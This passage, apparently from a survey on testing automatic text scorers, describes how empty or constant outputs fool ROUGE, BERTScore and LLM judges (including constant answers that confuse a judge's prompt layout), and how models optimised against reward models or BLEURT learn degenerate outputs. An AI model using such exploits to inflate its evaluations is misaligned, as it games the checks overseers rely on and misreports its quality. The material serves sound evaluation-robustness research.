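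Comparing the versions also shows why ROUGE-2 was more robust. Shorter runs bring in more words that the reference may contain, but they also create more joins between unrelated fragments, and the pair of words at a join is seldom in the reference. Shortening the runs from three words to two raised ROUGE-1 by 1.47 points and lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.55. BERTScore stayed at 87.80, as one would expect if it never reached the fragments.

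On METEOR, the second version ranks second, behind PNBERT, but this rank depends on which summarisers are in the table. A longer list in the same paper includes REFRESH, a summariser from 2018, with a score of 43.2. That list also gives PNBERT 40.3 instead of 41.2.

Mu and Lim also ranked the systems overall by combining the three ROUGE scores into one and then averaging each system's places on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore. The useless system came second, second and fourth, for an average of 2.7. This put it behind only SimCLS (1.7) and ahead of BART (3.3), so a reader who trusted several popular scorers together would have judged it the second-best system.

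Calling the fragments "useless" is slightly unfair, though. The model that picks the words has learned which parts of a news story tend to get into a summary, and someone who read the fragments about Pietersen would learn that his England career was in doubt. A defender of ROUGE-1 could say that it measured the choice of content, as it is supposed to, and that the fragments deserved their score. That seems right to me as a description of ROUGE-1, but it does not justify the way ROUGE-1 is usually used.

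Papers cite a higher ROUGE-1 score as evidence of a better summariser, but the fragments show that a system can rank first by matching content words while failing at everything else a summary needs.

### A single full stop

The simplest system in the paper, which outputs a lone full stop, has no such defence. Mu and Lim noticed that a full stop averages about 0.892 against natural sentences on BERTScore's default setting. That is 89.2 on the table's scale, higher than SimCLS and every other summariser there. For the Pietersen article, the full stop scored 88.47, the long string of characters 87.00 and the SimCLS summary 85.56. ROUGE and METEOR gave the full stop zero.

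The 0.892 is an average over natural sentences in general, and Mu and Lim do not list it as a result on the 11,490 test articles. Its lead over SimCLS is only about a third of a point, so their order could change on the full test set, but the score would still be far too high for a text with no content.

Mu and Lim liken the full stop to a backdoor and give no mechanism, but the way BERTScore works suggests one. When the output has a single token, precision is the similarity between that token and its closest match in the reference. Most references contain a full stop, so the match is likely to be good. Recall is the average similarity between that token and every token in the reference. It can still be high because embeddings from models of this kind tend to resemble one another even when the words are unrelated. A precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.84, for instance, would give an F-score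 of 0.892.

Many users of BERTScore rescale it, because raw scores crowd into a narrow band near the top of the range. They subtract a baseline $b$, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divide by what remains:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x-b}{1-b}$$

The baseline is itself the result of a kind of swapped-output test, so one might hope that subtracting it would deal with the full stop. It cannot. For two systems with average scores $x$ and $y$,

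$$\tilde{x}-\tilde{y} = \frac{x-y}{1-b}$$

Since $b$ is less than 1, the difference keeps its sign, so the system that was ahead stays ahead. Averaging does not change this, because the same $b$ applies to every text. With an illustrative baseline of 0.83, the full stop goes from 0.892 to 0.365 and SimCLS from 0.8885 to 0.344. Both scores now look mediocre instead of excellent, which is less misleading, but the full stop still scores higher, and the gap is almost six times as wide as before.

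A different baseline would at least make the problem visible. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap programs, uses a similar formula but sets $b$ to the score of a system that gives only uninformative answers, so that such a system gets 0 and perfect answers get 1. If $b$ for BERTScore were the full stop's score, SimCLS would get about −0.03 and the other five summarisers would get less. The ranking would stay the same, but the negative scores would be hard to miss.

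BERTScore can run on different language models, and a system that outputs only a full stop may score better with some than with others. A tester should try this system with the same model and settings that will be used for the results table, which takes one extra run of the scorer.

### Whether the flaw was known, and whether it matters

Mu and Lim concede that people who work on summaries already knew much of this, and they list earlier criticisms themselves: longer outputs tend to get higher ROUGE scores, ROUGE-L is unreliable when many different answers would be acceptable, and BERTScore correlates with human ratings no better than ROUGE does. But they argue that earlier critics had not built one system that exploits ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore together, and that their own system's outputs are much worse than those of summarisers trained to raise ROUGE.

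The objection is stronger for ROUGE-1 than they allow, since the shuffling argument gives the same result when worked out by hand. For the other scorers, a researcher can know about a weakness without knowing how much a system can gain from it. Someone who knew that METEOR does little to check grammar could still expect broken fragments to finish last. The fragments finished fourth or second, depending on the version, and a reader who sees a half-point lead in a results table can weigh the lead against that result.

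The other objection is that the attack is crude. Anyone who looked at a single output would reject it, and as Mu and Lim say, even a check for long runs of odd characters would catch it. They reply that it reflects badly on the scorers that a crude attack was enough to fool them, and that sturdier scorers would call for subtler attacks, such as fluent but false sentences. This is a good argument that the score alone can't establish that a system is good, but a weaker one that a useless system could win a contest in practice, because someone usually reads the outputs.

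About half of the summarisers in Mu and Lim's longer list came with a human evaluation. For the rest, readers have only the automatic scores, which could not have distinguished a working summariser from one that outputs fragments.

### Constant answers and LLM judges

An LLM judge takes account of grammar and meaning, so it would presumably reject fragments and full stops. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave such judges a harder test by submitting constant-answer systems to three public benchmarks that use an LLM judge to rank chat models.

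AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-1106-Preview, an OpenAI model from November 2023. Its main score is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins after a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard-Auto compares answers to 500 instructions with those of an earlier GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another. GPT-4-1106-Preview was also the judge in all three tests.

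The group assumed a cheater who can query the judge but cannot see its internals, and who has never seen the test questions. The cheater therefore needs one exploit that works on any question. A human judge would give a constant answer a win rate of zero, since it does not respond to any question.

Their first attempts failed, and a tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the judge was robust. They had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts that ask for a high grade or claim to deserve one, and these won less than 1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

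The constant outputs that succeeded cause the judge to misidentify which parts of its prompt are the answers to compare, and an automatic search on public questions made them more effective. The table compares them with the best results on each leaderboard before October 2024. AlpacaEval has separate lists for systems its maintainers have verified and systems the community has submitted.

| Submission | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | Arena-Hard-Auto (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
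|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified system | 57.5 | 51.3 | 82.6 | 8.96 |
| Best community system | 78.5 | 77.6 | – | – |
| Constant written by hand | 76.8 | 59.5 | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Constant improved by search | 86.5 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 9.55 |

The improved constant response beat every real system on AlpacaEval's headline figure and on MT-Bench. It tied with the best real system on Arena-Hard-Auto, since their 95 percent confidence intervals (roughly 82 to 84.5 and 81 to 84.5) overlap almost entirely. It fell just short of the best community system on AlpacaEval's raw win rate.

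The correction for length increased the reward for a text that contains no answer. It is meant to stop systems from winning by writing at length, so it raises the win rates of systems that write briefly. The constant is short, and its win rate rose from 76.9 to 86.5 percent. The version written by hand gained even more, rising from 59.5 to 76.8 percent.

The constant texts that Zheng and colleagues call transferable were found using a handful of public questions and also worked on unseen test questions. This makes the exploit universal, so keeping the test questions secret is no protection. But Zheng and colleagues built a separate text for each benchmark to suit its prompt layout, and they did not show that one text wins on all three.

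An automatic judge can agree well with human raters and still be fooled by a system that does no useful work. In AlpacaEval's validation, a GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human raters 69.2 percent of the time, more often than an individual human rater did. Its ranking of systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. But none of the systems in that validation was designed to confuse the judge.

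The group then repeated the AlpacaEval test with two open models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, as judges. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Submission | Llama-3-8B as judge (%) | Llama-3-70B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, a real system | 48.1 | 30.5 |
| Constant written by hand | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Constant improved by search | 95.4 | 95.1 |
| Constant improved by search on the test questions | 99.8 | 99.4 |

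The handwritten constant, which had done so well against GPT-4, was nearly useless against the Llama models. The group suggest that these models are harder to mislead because they follow instructions less well. The search still raised the win rate from almost nothing to 95 percent, though it needed many more steps than against GPT-4. Seeing the test questions added only about four more points.

A low score for one constant output is weak evidence that a scorer is robust, because a different constant might score higher. The result means little unless the tester reports how hard they searched for a better one. A single useless system that wins is enough to refute the claim of robustness, however much searching it took to find.

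A real cheat would probably not submit only the same text for every question. The group also attached their text to ordinary answers from GPT-3.5, which started from a higher win rate and also ended above 90 percent. Because those submissions contain genuine answers, a test limited to useless systems would not cover them.

### Judges newer than 2023

GPT-4-1106-Preview is an old model, and the benchmarks have since changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that the current official judge for Arena-Hard v2.0 is Gemini 2.5 with a control for style, and that GPT-4.1 is the alternative. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software package that runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and other benchmarks, includes its own open-weight judge. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared 22 ordinary chat models on Arena-Hard v2.0 and AlpacaEval using five newer judges, including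 DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the constant-answer test on any of these judges. The 86.5 percent result comes from one judge and one prompt layout, and nobody seems to know what the same effort would achieve today.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest later evidence. Its judges had an easier task because they were given the correct answer along with the question and a response, and only had to decide whether the response matched. The researchers tested ten responses with no content, each at most a few words long, and submitted the same response to every question. The share of questions on which a judge accepts such a response is the accuracy that a system would get by always giving it. The table shows results on a set of factual and common-sense questions.

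| Judge | Average over ten constants (%) | Most successful constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Llama-3-70B would judge a system that does no useful work to be competent, but Claude 4 would not. How often a judge accepts useless responses also depends on the questions. For example, o1 accepted one constant response 3.4 percent of the time on this set and 10.8 percent of the time on another. A model trained specially to verify answers accepted a blank response on 26.7 percent of problems in this set and 66.8 percent of problems from a mathematics test. Because a judge that passes on one test set may fail on another, testers have to run the useless systems on the same inputs as the real ones.

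We can't tell from these figures how the newer judges would fare against Zheng and colleagues' constant responses. The low rates for o1 and Claude 4 are encouraging, but they come from short, simple texts, and simple texts also did badly against GPT-4 in 2024. If following instructions closely makes a judge vulnerable, newer models could even be easier to mislead, although their developers have had two years to train them against such confusion.

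Scoring a constant answer on Arena-Hard would take only 1,000 calls to the judge, the same as for any other system on the leaderboard, because the benchmark has 500 hard questions and the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. Searching for a constant answer that scores higher would take more calls, but the organisers could publish the naive result in the same table as the real systems and state how much searching, if any, went into it.

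## Changing texts in controlled ways and watching the score

Someone who wants a higher score is more likely to embellish a real answer than to submit an empty one, and testing a scorer on useless systems reveals little about whether embellishment works. A tester can check this by changing all of a set of real outputs in one known way and scoring them again. Because the tester chose the change, they know which way the score should move.

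### The paired test step by step

The tester collects outputs from real systems and scores each one. They then make a single change to every output, such as adding two sentences of filler, and leave the inputs and references alone. After rescoring the changed outputs with the same settings, they subtract each original score from the new one. If $s_i$ is the score of text $i$ and $s_i^M$ its score after change $M$, the mean paired change over $n$ texts is

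$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^M - s_i\right)$$

A paired t-test shows whether this change is larger than chance would explain. It divides the mean difference by its standard error, $t = \bar{\Delta}/(s_{\Delta}/\sqrt{n})$, where $s_{\Delta}$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

Suppose an LLM judge grades eight summaries from 1 to 10, before and after the tester adds filler.

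| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 1.31 |
| With filler | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.31 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

Here $t$ is 0.5 / (0.53/√8), or 2.65. With eight pairs, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires at least 1.89, so the rise is significant. Without pairing, the tester would treat the two rows as unrelated sets of summaries, and $t$ would be only 0.76, too low to be significant, because the variation between good and bad summaries is large compared with the half-point rise.

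Significance says little about size, since even a trivial rise becomes significant in a large enough sample. Xu and colleagues therefore also report the standardized mean difference,

$$d = \frac{\mu_M - \mu}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the original scores, and $\mu_M$ and $\sigma_M$ those of the changed texts. In the example, $d$ is 0.5/1.31, or 0.38, so filler raises the average by 0.38 of the usual spread between summaries. Because $d$ has no units, testers can compare scorers that use different scales. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

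### Choosing the changes and checking them

Xu and colleagues used six degradations. They replaced a text with one written for a different task, deleted every other sentence, had a language model fill the resulting gaps, cut the text to a small fraction of its length, reversed its verdict, or had a model write a new version from weak context, such as a news story's headline and first paragraph. They also used six manipulations, in which they rephrased the text, added meaningless filler, or made its opinion more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme.

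These tests are reliable only if each change does what the tester intended. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, altered students' short science answers and found that swapping words for synonyms hurt an LLM grader's accuracy more than typing errors did. But in the cases they examined closely, the synonyms had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the grader had some reason to mark the answers down. A tester should read a sample of the changed texts before blaming the scorer. Better still, people can rate both versions without knowing which is the original.

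The tester should also count how many texts changed. Xu and colleagues' software keeps the original text whenever the rewriting model fails. Each unchanged text adds a score difference of roughly zero, which pulls the average towards zero and makes a manipulation test easier to pass.

### What raised the scores of LLM judges

Xu and colleagues ran these tests on seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Some changes don't apply to every dataset (a medical answer, for example, has no verdict to reverse), so they ran 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests on each scorer, mostly on samples of up to about 200 texts. The table shows the results for four LLM judges and the judges' correlations with human ratings on SummEval (news summaries) and MedAESQA (medical answers).

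| Judge | Correlation, SummEval | Correlation, MedAESQA | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.400 | 0.315 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.450 | 0.301 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.477 | 0.256 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.452 | 0.208 | 10 | 26 |

On three of the four datasets with numerical human ratings, every judge agreed with people better than any other kind of scorer did. On the fourth, MedAESQA, every judge except GPT-4o-mini did. BERTScore, the best of the older scorers on SummEval, reached a correlation of 0.252. Someone choosing a scorer by correlation would therefore pick a judge, even though each judge gave significantly higher scores in more than half of the manipulation tests.

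Taken together, the four judges failed most often on peer reviews, where manipulations raised scores in 58 of 72 tests, compared with 20 of 32 on answers to questions and 5 of 16 on summaries. Reviews consist largely of opinions, which may be harder to check against a reference than facts are. The comparison is rough, though, because the manipulations also differed between datasets.

A count of failures also gives a slight rise the same weight as a large one. On one peer-grading dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed five of six manipulation tests, but the rises were only 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose by 1.09 to 1.74 standard deviations on the three peer-review datasets when the rewriting made reviews more favourable. Both judges look weak in the table, but manipulation would raise GPT-4o-mini's scores far more.

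Some of these rises may have little to do with the intended manipulation. On the same peer-grading dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored reviews 0.13 standard deviations higher when their claims had been hedged, when their claims had been exaggerated and when the reviews had only been rephrased. Hedging and exaggeration are opposites, so the most likely explanation is that the judge scored the language model's prose higher than the students'. Comparing the hedged version with the rephrased one, instead of the original, would isolate the effect of hedging.

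Whether a scorer should reward better prose depends on what it is meant to measure. Xu and colleagues want the score to reflect information, so they count the rise as a failure. Someone who wants to measure overall quality could reasonably disagree, because clarity is part of quality.

The most surprising failures came from the degradation that rewrites a text from weak context. All four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's degradation failures involved it. On MedAESQA, Sonnet should have lowered the scores of the superficial answers, but it raised them by 1.18 standard deviations, with the lower end of the 95 percent interval above 0.9. GPT-5-mini raised them by 1.01. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the new answers, so Sonnet's preference for its own model family might explain part of its increase, but it can't explain GPT-5-mini's.

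It is less certain that the new answers were worse. MedAESQA's original answers were also machine-written, and a capable model given only a medical question may well write a better one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten texts are fluent and only sometimes leave out important information, and they did not have people rate them. All four judges did score such rewrites lower on a dataset of opinion summaries and on one of the peer-review datasets. The figure of 1.18 therefore reflects either a serious weakness in the judge or new answers that were no worse than the originals, and human ratings of the pairs would settle which.

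### Why a scorer must pass both kinds of test

A scorer that always returns the same number would pass all 30 manipulation tests and fail all 37 degradation tests. Good results on the manipulation tests are therefore weak evidence that a scorer works unless its scores also fall when texts lose information.

Researchers ran degradation tests on neural scorers before LLM judges became common. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) deleted a fifth of the words in students' essays, choosing those the grader relied on least. One grader's scores fell by less than 1 percent, although the essays were no longer grammatical. In an earlier study, deleting a similar share at random had lowered scores by 20 percent, so a scorer can pass an ordinary deletion test and still ignore much of the text.

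He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, made such tests more systematic. They damaged human-written texts in a known way and compared the average scores of the original and damaged sets. A scorer failed if the damaged set did not score lower. They also increased the damage in steps and expected the score to fall at each step. For example, a text that has lost 20 percent of its words should score below one that has lost 10 percent.

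Most scorers passed most of these tests, but many, including versions of ROUGE, BERTScore and COMET, failed when He and colleagues cut off the end of a summary. BERTScore's precision rose as the text got shorter, which cancelled out the fall in recall. He and colleagues suspect that the openings of two summaries of the same article overlap more than their endings do.

Deleting the end of a summary can raise its F-score. Suppose a 60-word summary shares 30 words with a 50-word reference, for an F-score of 2 × 30 / (60 + 50), or 0.55. If the last 20 words contain only 4 of those matches, deleting them removes a third of the summary but leaves 26 matches in 40 words, which raises the F-score to 2 × 26 / (40 + 50), or 0.58. He et al. recommend reporting precision and recall alongside the F-score, or giving recall more weight.

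The position of an error can affect a score as much as the error's size. MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, gave undamaged texts 0.961 in its default version. He and colleagues then replaced ten consecutive tokens in each text with random ones. The score fell to 0.949 when the random tokens were at the start and to 0.005 when they were at the end. A test that damaged only the endings would have made MAUVE seem extremely sensitive.

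A scorer that penalises every change would pass both kinds of test, so passing them is not enough. On one of Xu and colleagues' peer-review datasets, rephrasing lowered ROUGE-L by 1.97 standard deviations, even though the rewriting model had instructions to keep the meaning. This result passes a manipulation test because the score did not rise, but the score should not have fallen either.

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, studied this opposite error, which they call over-penalizing. They used a search to find small changes to German–English translations that lowered BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET by more than one standard deviation, then asked people to rate some of the original and changed versions. In one example, replacing "pot" with "casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.44 standard deviations and the human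 rating by 0.95.

The automatic score fell significantly more than the human rating in 25 of 36 combinations of scorer, contest year and search method. Because Huang and Baldwin kept only changes that caused a large fall, this result shows that over-penalizing happens but not how common it is. It also shows that the usual degradation test is incomplete, because that test checks only that the score falls. To learn whether the score falls by the right amount, the tester needs human ratings of both versions.

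BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, even though newer scorers agree better with human judgments. So controlled changes can supplement human ratings of ordinary outputs but can't replace them.

### How much a pass is worth

A scorer passes a manipulation test when the tester finds no significant rise in its scores, so a small sample can hide a real weakness. If the tester used only the first four of the eight summaries in the worked example, the mean rise would still be half a point, but $t$ would fall to 1.73. That is below the threshold of 2.35 for four pairs, so the same judge would pass.

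Using an equivalence margin means requiring evidence that any rise in the scores is negligible, so a scorer can't pass just because the sample was too small to detect a rise. Before running the test, the tester chooses the largest rise that would be too small to matter, for instance 0.2 points. The scorer passes only if the upper confidence limit for the mean change is below that margin. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit is 0.86 for the eight summaries and 1.18 for the four, so the judge fails in both cases.

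A tighter margin needs many more texts. If the differences vary as they do in the example and their average is exactly zero, 22 texts are enough for a margin of 0.2 points, but a margin of 0.05 requires more than 300.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, chose their sample size in a similar way. They tested a scorer that grades students' written answers about how to handle difficult situations. Language models identify relevant features in each answer, and a regression turns these into a grade from 1 to 5. Simulations showed that about 500 answers would give a 95 percent interval for $d$ narrower than 0.2, so they used 545. The table shows the results of adding text to each answer.

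| Added text | Mean score (original 3.11) | $d$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the answer | 2.82 | −0.24 | −0.33 to −0.16 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.07 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.09 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, the scorer passes the first three tests. Restating the scenario made answers 77 percent longer on average but did not raise the score meaningfully. Copying the answer lowered the grade, whereas it had raised an earlier neural grader's score by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The scorer fails the stock sentence test. A small reward may be fair because the sentence is relevant, but a student could memorise it and use it in every answer.

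Writing style affected scores slightly, although the scorer is supposed to ignore it. Answers that a language model had rewritten at about a third-grade reading level averaged 2.89, and those rewritten at a thirteenth-grade level averaged 3.22. Walsh and Ivan emphasise that differences of up to about six grades had little effect. The simplest versions were also shorter, so they may have lost some content.

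Off-topic answers lost marks, but not always enough. The average score fell to 1.69 when Walsh and Ivan paired each answer with a question about a different skill, but only to 2.38 when the new question was about the same skill. The lowest grade is 1, so answers in the same-skill case kept about two thirds of the points they had originally earned above the minimum. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one scorer, so others should repeat the work before relying on the results.

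Running many tests creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. At the 5 percent level, 30 independent tests of a perfectly robust scorer would produce 1.5 failures on average, with a 79 percent chance of at least one. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 30 would need a p-value below 0.0017. Xu and colleagues describe no correction, but 18 failures are far too many to be due to chance.

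Walsh and Ivan's spelling tests probably produced a false positive. The tests corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of the characters in each answer, in ten steps. Scores hardly changed until the error rate reached 35 percent, except for a slight rise at 10 percent, where the interval for $d$ was 0.01 to 0.18. Chance explains this rise better than a real benefit from typing errors does, because there was no clear effect at 5 or 15 percent. A correction for ten tests would probably remove the result.

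A correction for multiple tests can also be misused. If a scorer passes by showing no significant rise, a stricter significance level makes every test easier to pass, so adding more tests makes the scorer look safer. Requiring the scorer to show that any rise is below a set margin avoids this problem. If it must do so in every test, each test can keep the ordinary 5 percent level, because a scorer with a real weakness has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test that targets it.

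### When vague answers do not pay

Some automatic graders only have to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) calls this task answer matching and tests four small language models on it. Two of these models also wrote the answers, using questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two difficult knowledge tests. They answered once under ordinary instructions and once under each of three sets of instructions meant to game the matcher. One set told the model to write at length, another to be vague and include several possible answers when unsure, and the third to give the correct answer first and contradict it later.

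Khatore and colleagues expected vagueness and length to raise scores, but the average score usually fell. The answers were newly written, not edited, so some of the drop may have come from worse answers instead of stricter grading. Either cause would be a reason not to try this strategy.

Their claim that baseline answers almost always won is a little too strong. For vague answers on GPQA Diamond, $d$ was positive in 12 of 32 combinations of answering model, matcher, question type and scoring format. Most of these rises were small. The largest, 0.30, came from Gemma-2-2B, a matcher so lenient that it sometimes accepted every answer in a subset. A score already at its maximum cannot rise, so a high pass rate for such a matcher would not show that it is robust.

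Khatore and colleagues also compared two scoring formats. Binary matchers marked each answer correct or incorrect, while continuous matchers scored it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Gaming counted as successful on a question if the gamed answer scored higher than the ordinary one, and by this measure binary scoring was more robust. On GPQA Diamond, vagueness succeeded on at most 9 percent of questions under binary scoring and on 13 to 49 percent under continuous scoring.

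This comparison favours binary scoring by design, because a rise of a tenth counts as a success on the continuous scale but can't occur on the binary one. The mean of $d$ over the 16 combinations in each format is −0.14 for both. Binary scores are clearly harder to shift on a single question, but these results don't show that binary scoring protects a system's average any better.

A success rate can also mislead because it leaves out drops in score. In one continuous test, vague answers scored higher on 33 percent of the questions, but the average score fell by 0.48 standard deviations. Someone trying to game the scorer who looked only at the successes would adopt a strategy that lowers their rank.

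### From a change in score to a change in rank

Whether a rise changes a ranking depends on the gap between the systems. If system A leads system B, and a manipulation of all B's outputs raises B's average by $\bar{\Delta}_B$, then B overtakes A when

$$\bar{\Delta}_B > \bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$$

where $\bar{s}_A$ and $\bar{s}_B$ are the original averages. The comparison needs points on the scorer's own scale, so a tester who has only $d$ must first multiply it by the standard deviation of scores across texts.

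An effect that is small relative to the spread of individual text scores can still change the ranking of systems, because system averages lie much closer together. Among the six summarisers that Mu and Lim compared, SimCLS leads T5 by only 0.19 points on BERTScore. If individual summaries had an illustrative standard deviation of 2 points, a manipulation with a $d$ of 0.1 would add 0.2 points to T5's average and put it first. On ROUGE-1, SimCLS leads BART by 2.51 points. With an illustrative standard deviation of 12 points, the same $d$ would add 1.2 points to BART's average, and SimCLS would still lead. No single value of $d$ is therefore safe for every scorer.

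A more direct test is to manipulate every output of the lower-ranked system, rescore them and compare the new average with the higher-ranked system's. This is better than applying a score change measured on other texts, because a system that already writes long, confident answers may gain little from added length or confidence. The tester can randomly resample the test inputs many times and recalculate the gap each time to see how often the ranking changes. An equivalence margin for the manipulation test should be smaller than the score gaps that users of the scorer treat as meaningful.

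Xu and colleagues report shifts in score but not the score gaps between the systems that wrote the texts. Their results therefore show that LLM judges can be made to give higher scores, but not how many rankings would change.

The same calculation works for over-penalizing. If harmlessly rephrasing the top system's outputs lowers its average score by more than its lead, the scorer would rank a weaker system first only because the better one's outputs were worded differently.

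## Training or selecting against the scorer

A fixed list of changes can reveal only the weaknesses that the tester thought of, but a system trained or selected for its score can exploit weaknesses that nobody has listed. A tester can look for these by optimizing a system for the scorer and then checking whether people still rate its output highly.

### What a fixed list misses

*Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of altering replies from four dialogue datasets so that they deserve a low rating but get a high score. The first used fixed rules, such as jumbling the reply or negating what the previous speaker had said. The second was a search in which a language model repeatedly revised the reply based on how earlier attempts had scored. Averaged over seven scorers that need no reference, jumbling succeeded on 8 to 31 percent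 of replies, depending on the dataset, negation on 44 to 52 percent, and the search on 90 to 94 percent.

The gap between the search and the fixed changes was widest where the fixed changes rarely fooled the scorer. On one dataset, a judge built on the open model Vicuna-13B fell for jumbling 5 percent of the time, negation 2 percent, and the search 75 percent.

The comparison favours the search because the same language model, used in place of human raters, served both to guide the search and to determine which attempts had succeeded. Some successes may be decent replies that this model scored too low. However, Chen and colleagues inspected some of the successes by hand, and such errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 5 to 75 percent.

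A reward model, which is a scorer trained to predict which of two texts people prefer, can also judge small edits correctly and still fail when a system is optimised against it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues swapped the roles of the people mentioned in summaries, and their larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2 percent of the time. But when they optimised summarisers heavily against an earlier reward model, its scores eventually ran opposite to people's preferences. The two results come from different versions of the model, so they don't prove that a single scorer can show both behaviours.

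### Raising the pressure in steps

The tester keeps the scorer fixed and optimizes against it with increasing pressure. In re-ranking, the number of candidates per input, $n$, sets the pressure. The ordinary system has $n = 1$, and the tester raises $n$ to 4, 16 and 64. In training, the tester uses the score as the reward and saves checkpoints along the way, or repeats the training with looser limits on how far the model may move from its starting point.

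At each step, people rate a sample of the outputs without knowing which step produced them. If people are too expensive, a more trusted scorer can take their place. The scorer fails if its average score keeps rising after the average rating has started to fall. A later, worse version of the system then outscores an earlier, better one, which meets Mu and Lim's failure condition if the drop in quality is large enough to matter.

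Stiennon and colleagues followed this procedure with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a series of summarisers against a reward model, each under a weaker limit than the last, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse. In a re-ranking test, quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they selected them by their reward models.

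Re-ranking needs only one pool of candidates per input, because a tester who generates 1,024 candidates can use subsets of them to work out the results for every smaller $n$. With six steps (1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates) and 100 inputs, people have to read at most 600 texts, and often fewer, because the same candidate may score highest at several steps.

### Translation systems that stopped translating

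A translation model normally learns by giving high probability to the words of human translations. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained models this way and then continued with minimum risk training, which makes a scorer the target. For each source sentence, the model writes twelve candidate translations. The training then reduces the expected loss

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

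where $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ its reference, $\hat{y}$ a candidate, and $P$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives that candidate. The loss $\Delta$ is low when the scorer gives the candidate a high score.

Suppose the loss is 1 minus the score, and the model gives candidate translation A a probability of 0.7 and candidate B 0.3. If A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.90, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Making the two equally likely lowers the loss to 0.15, so training shifts probability to B, whether or not B is the better translation.

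Yan and colleagues trained models on each of six scorers to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. The English–German model trained on BLEURT stopped translating. Two outputs, which differ by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. Both are a clumsy German hotel review that praises the location and the staff. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation.

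The model still wrote a few other sentences. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, was 6.58 bits, compared with 11.55 for the references. This is equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences instead of 3,000. During training, the average BLEURT score rose by 15 percent, while BLEU fell to zero.

BARTScore uses a language model to estimate how likely a translation is given the reference and how likely the reference is given the translation. The German–English model trained to score well on it failed in a different way, by repeating single words. Its two most common outputs were "Mallorca" repeated over and over. Yan and colleagues suggest that probability-based scorers tend to reward text that is easy to generate. When they used only the probability of the reference given the translation, the model learned endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering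 the score.

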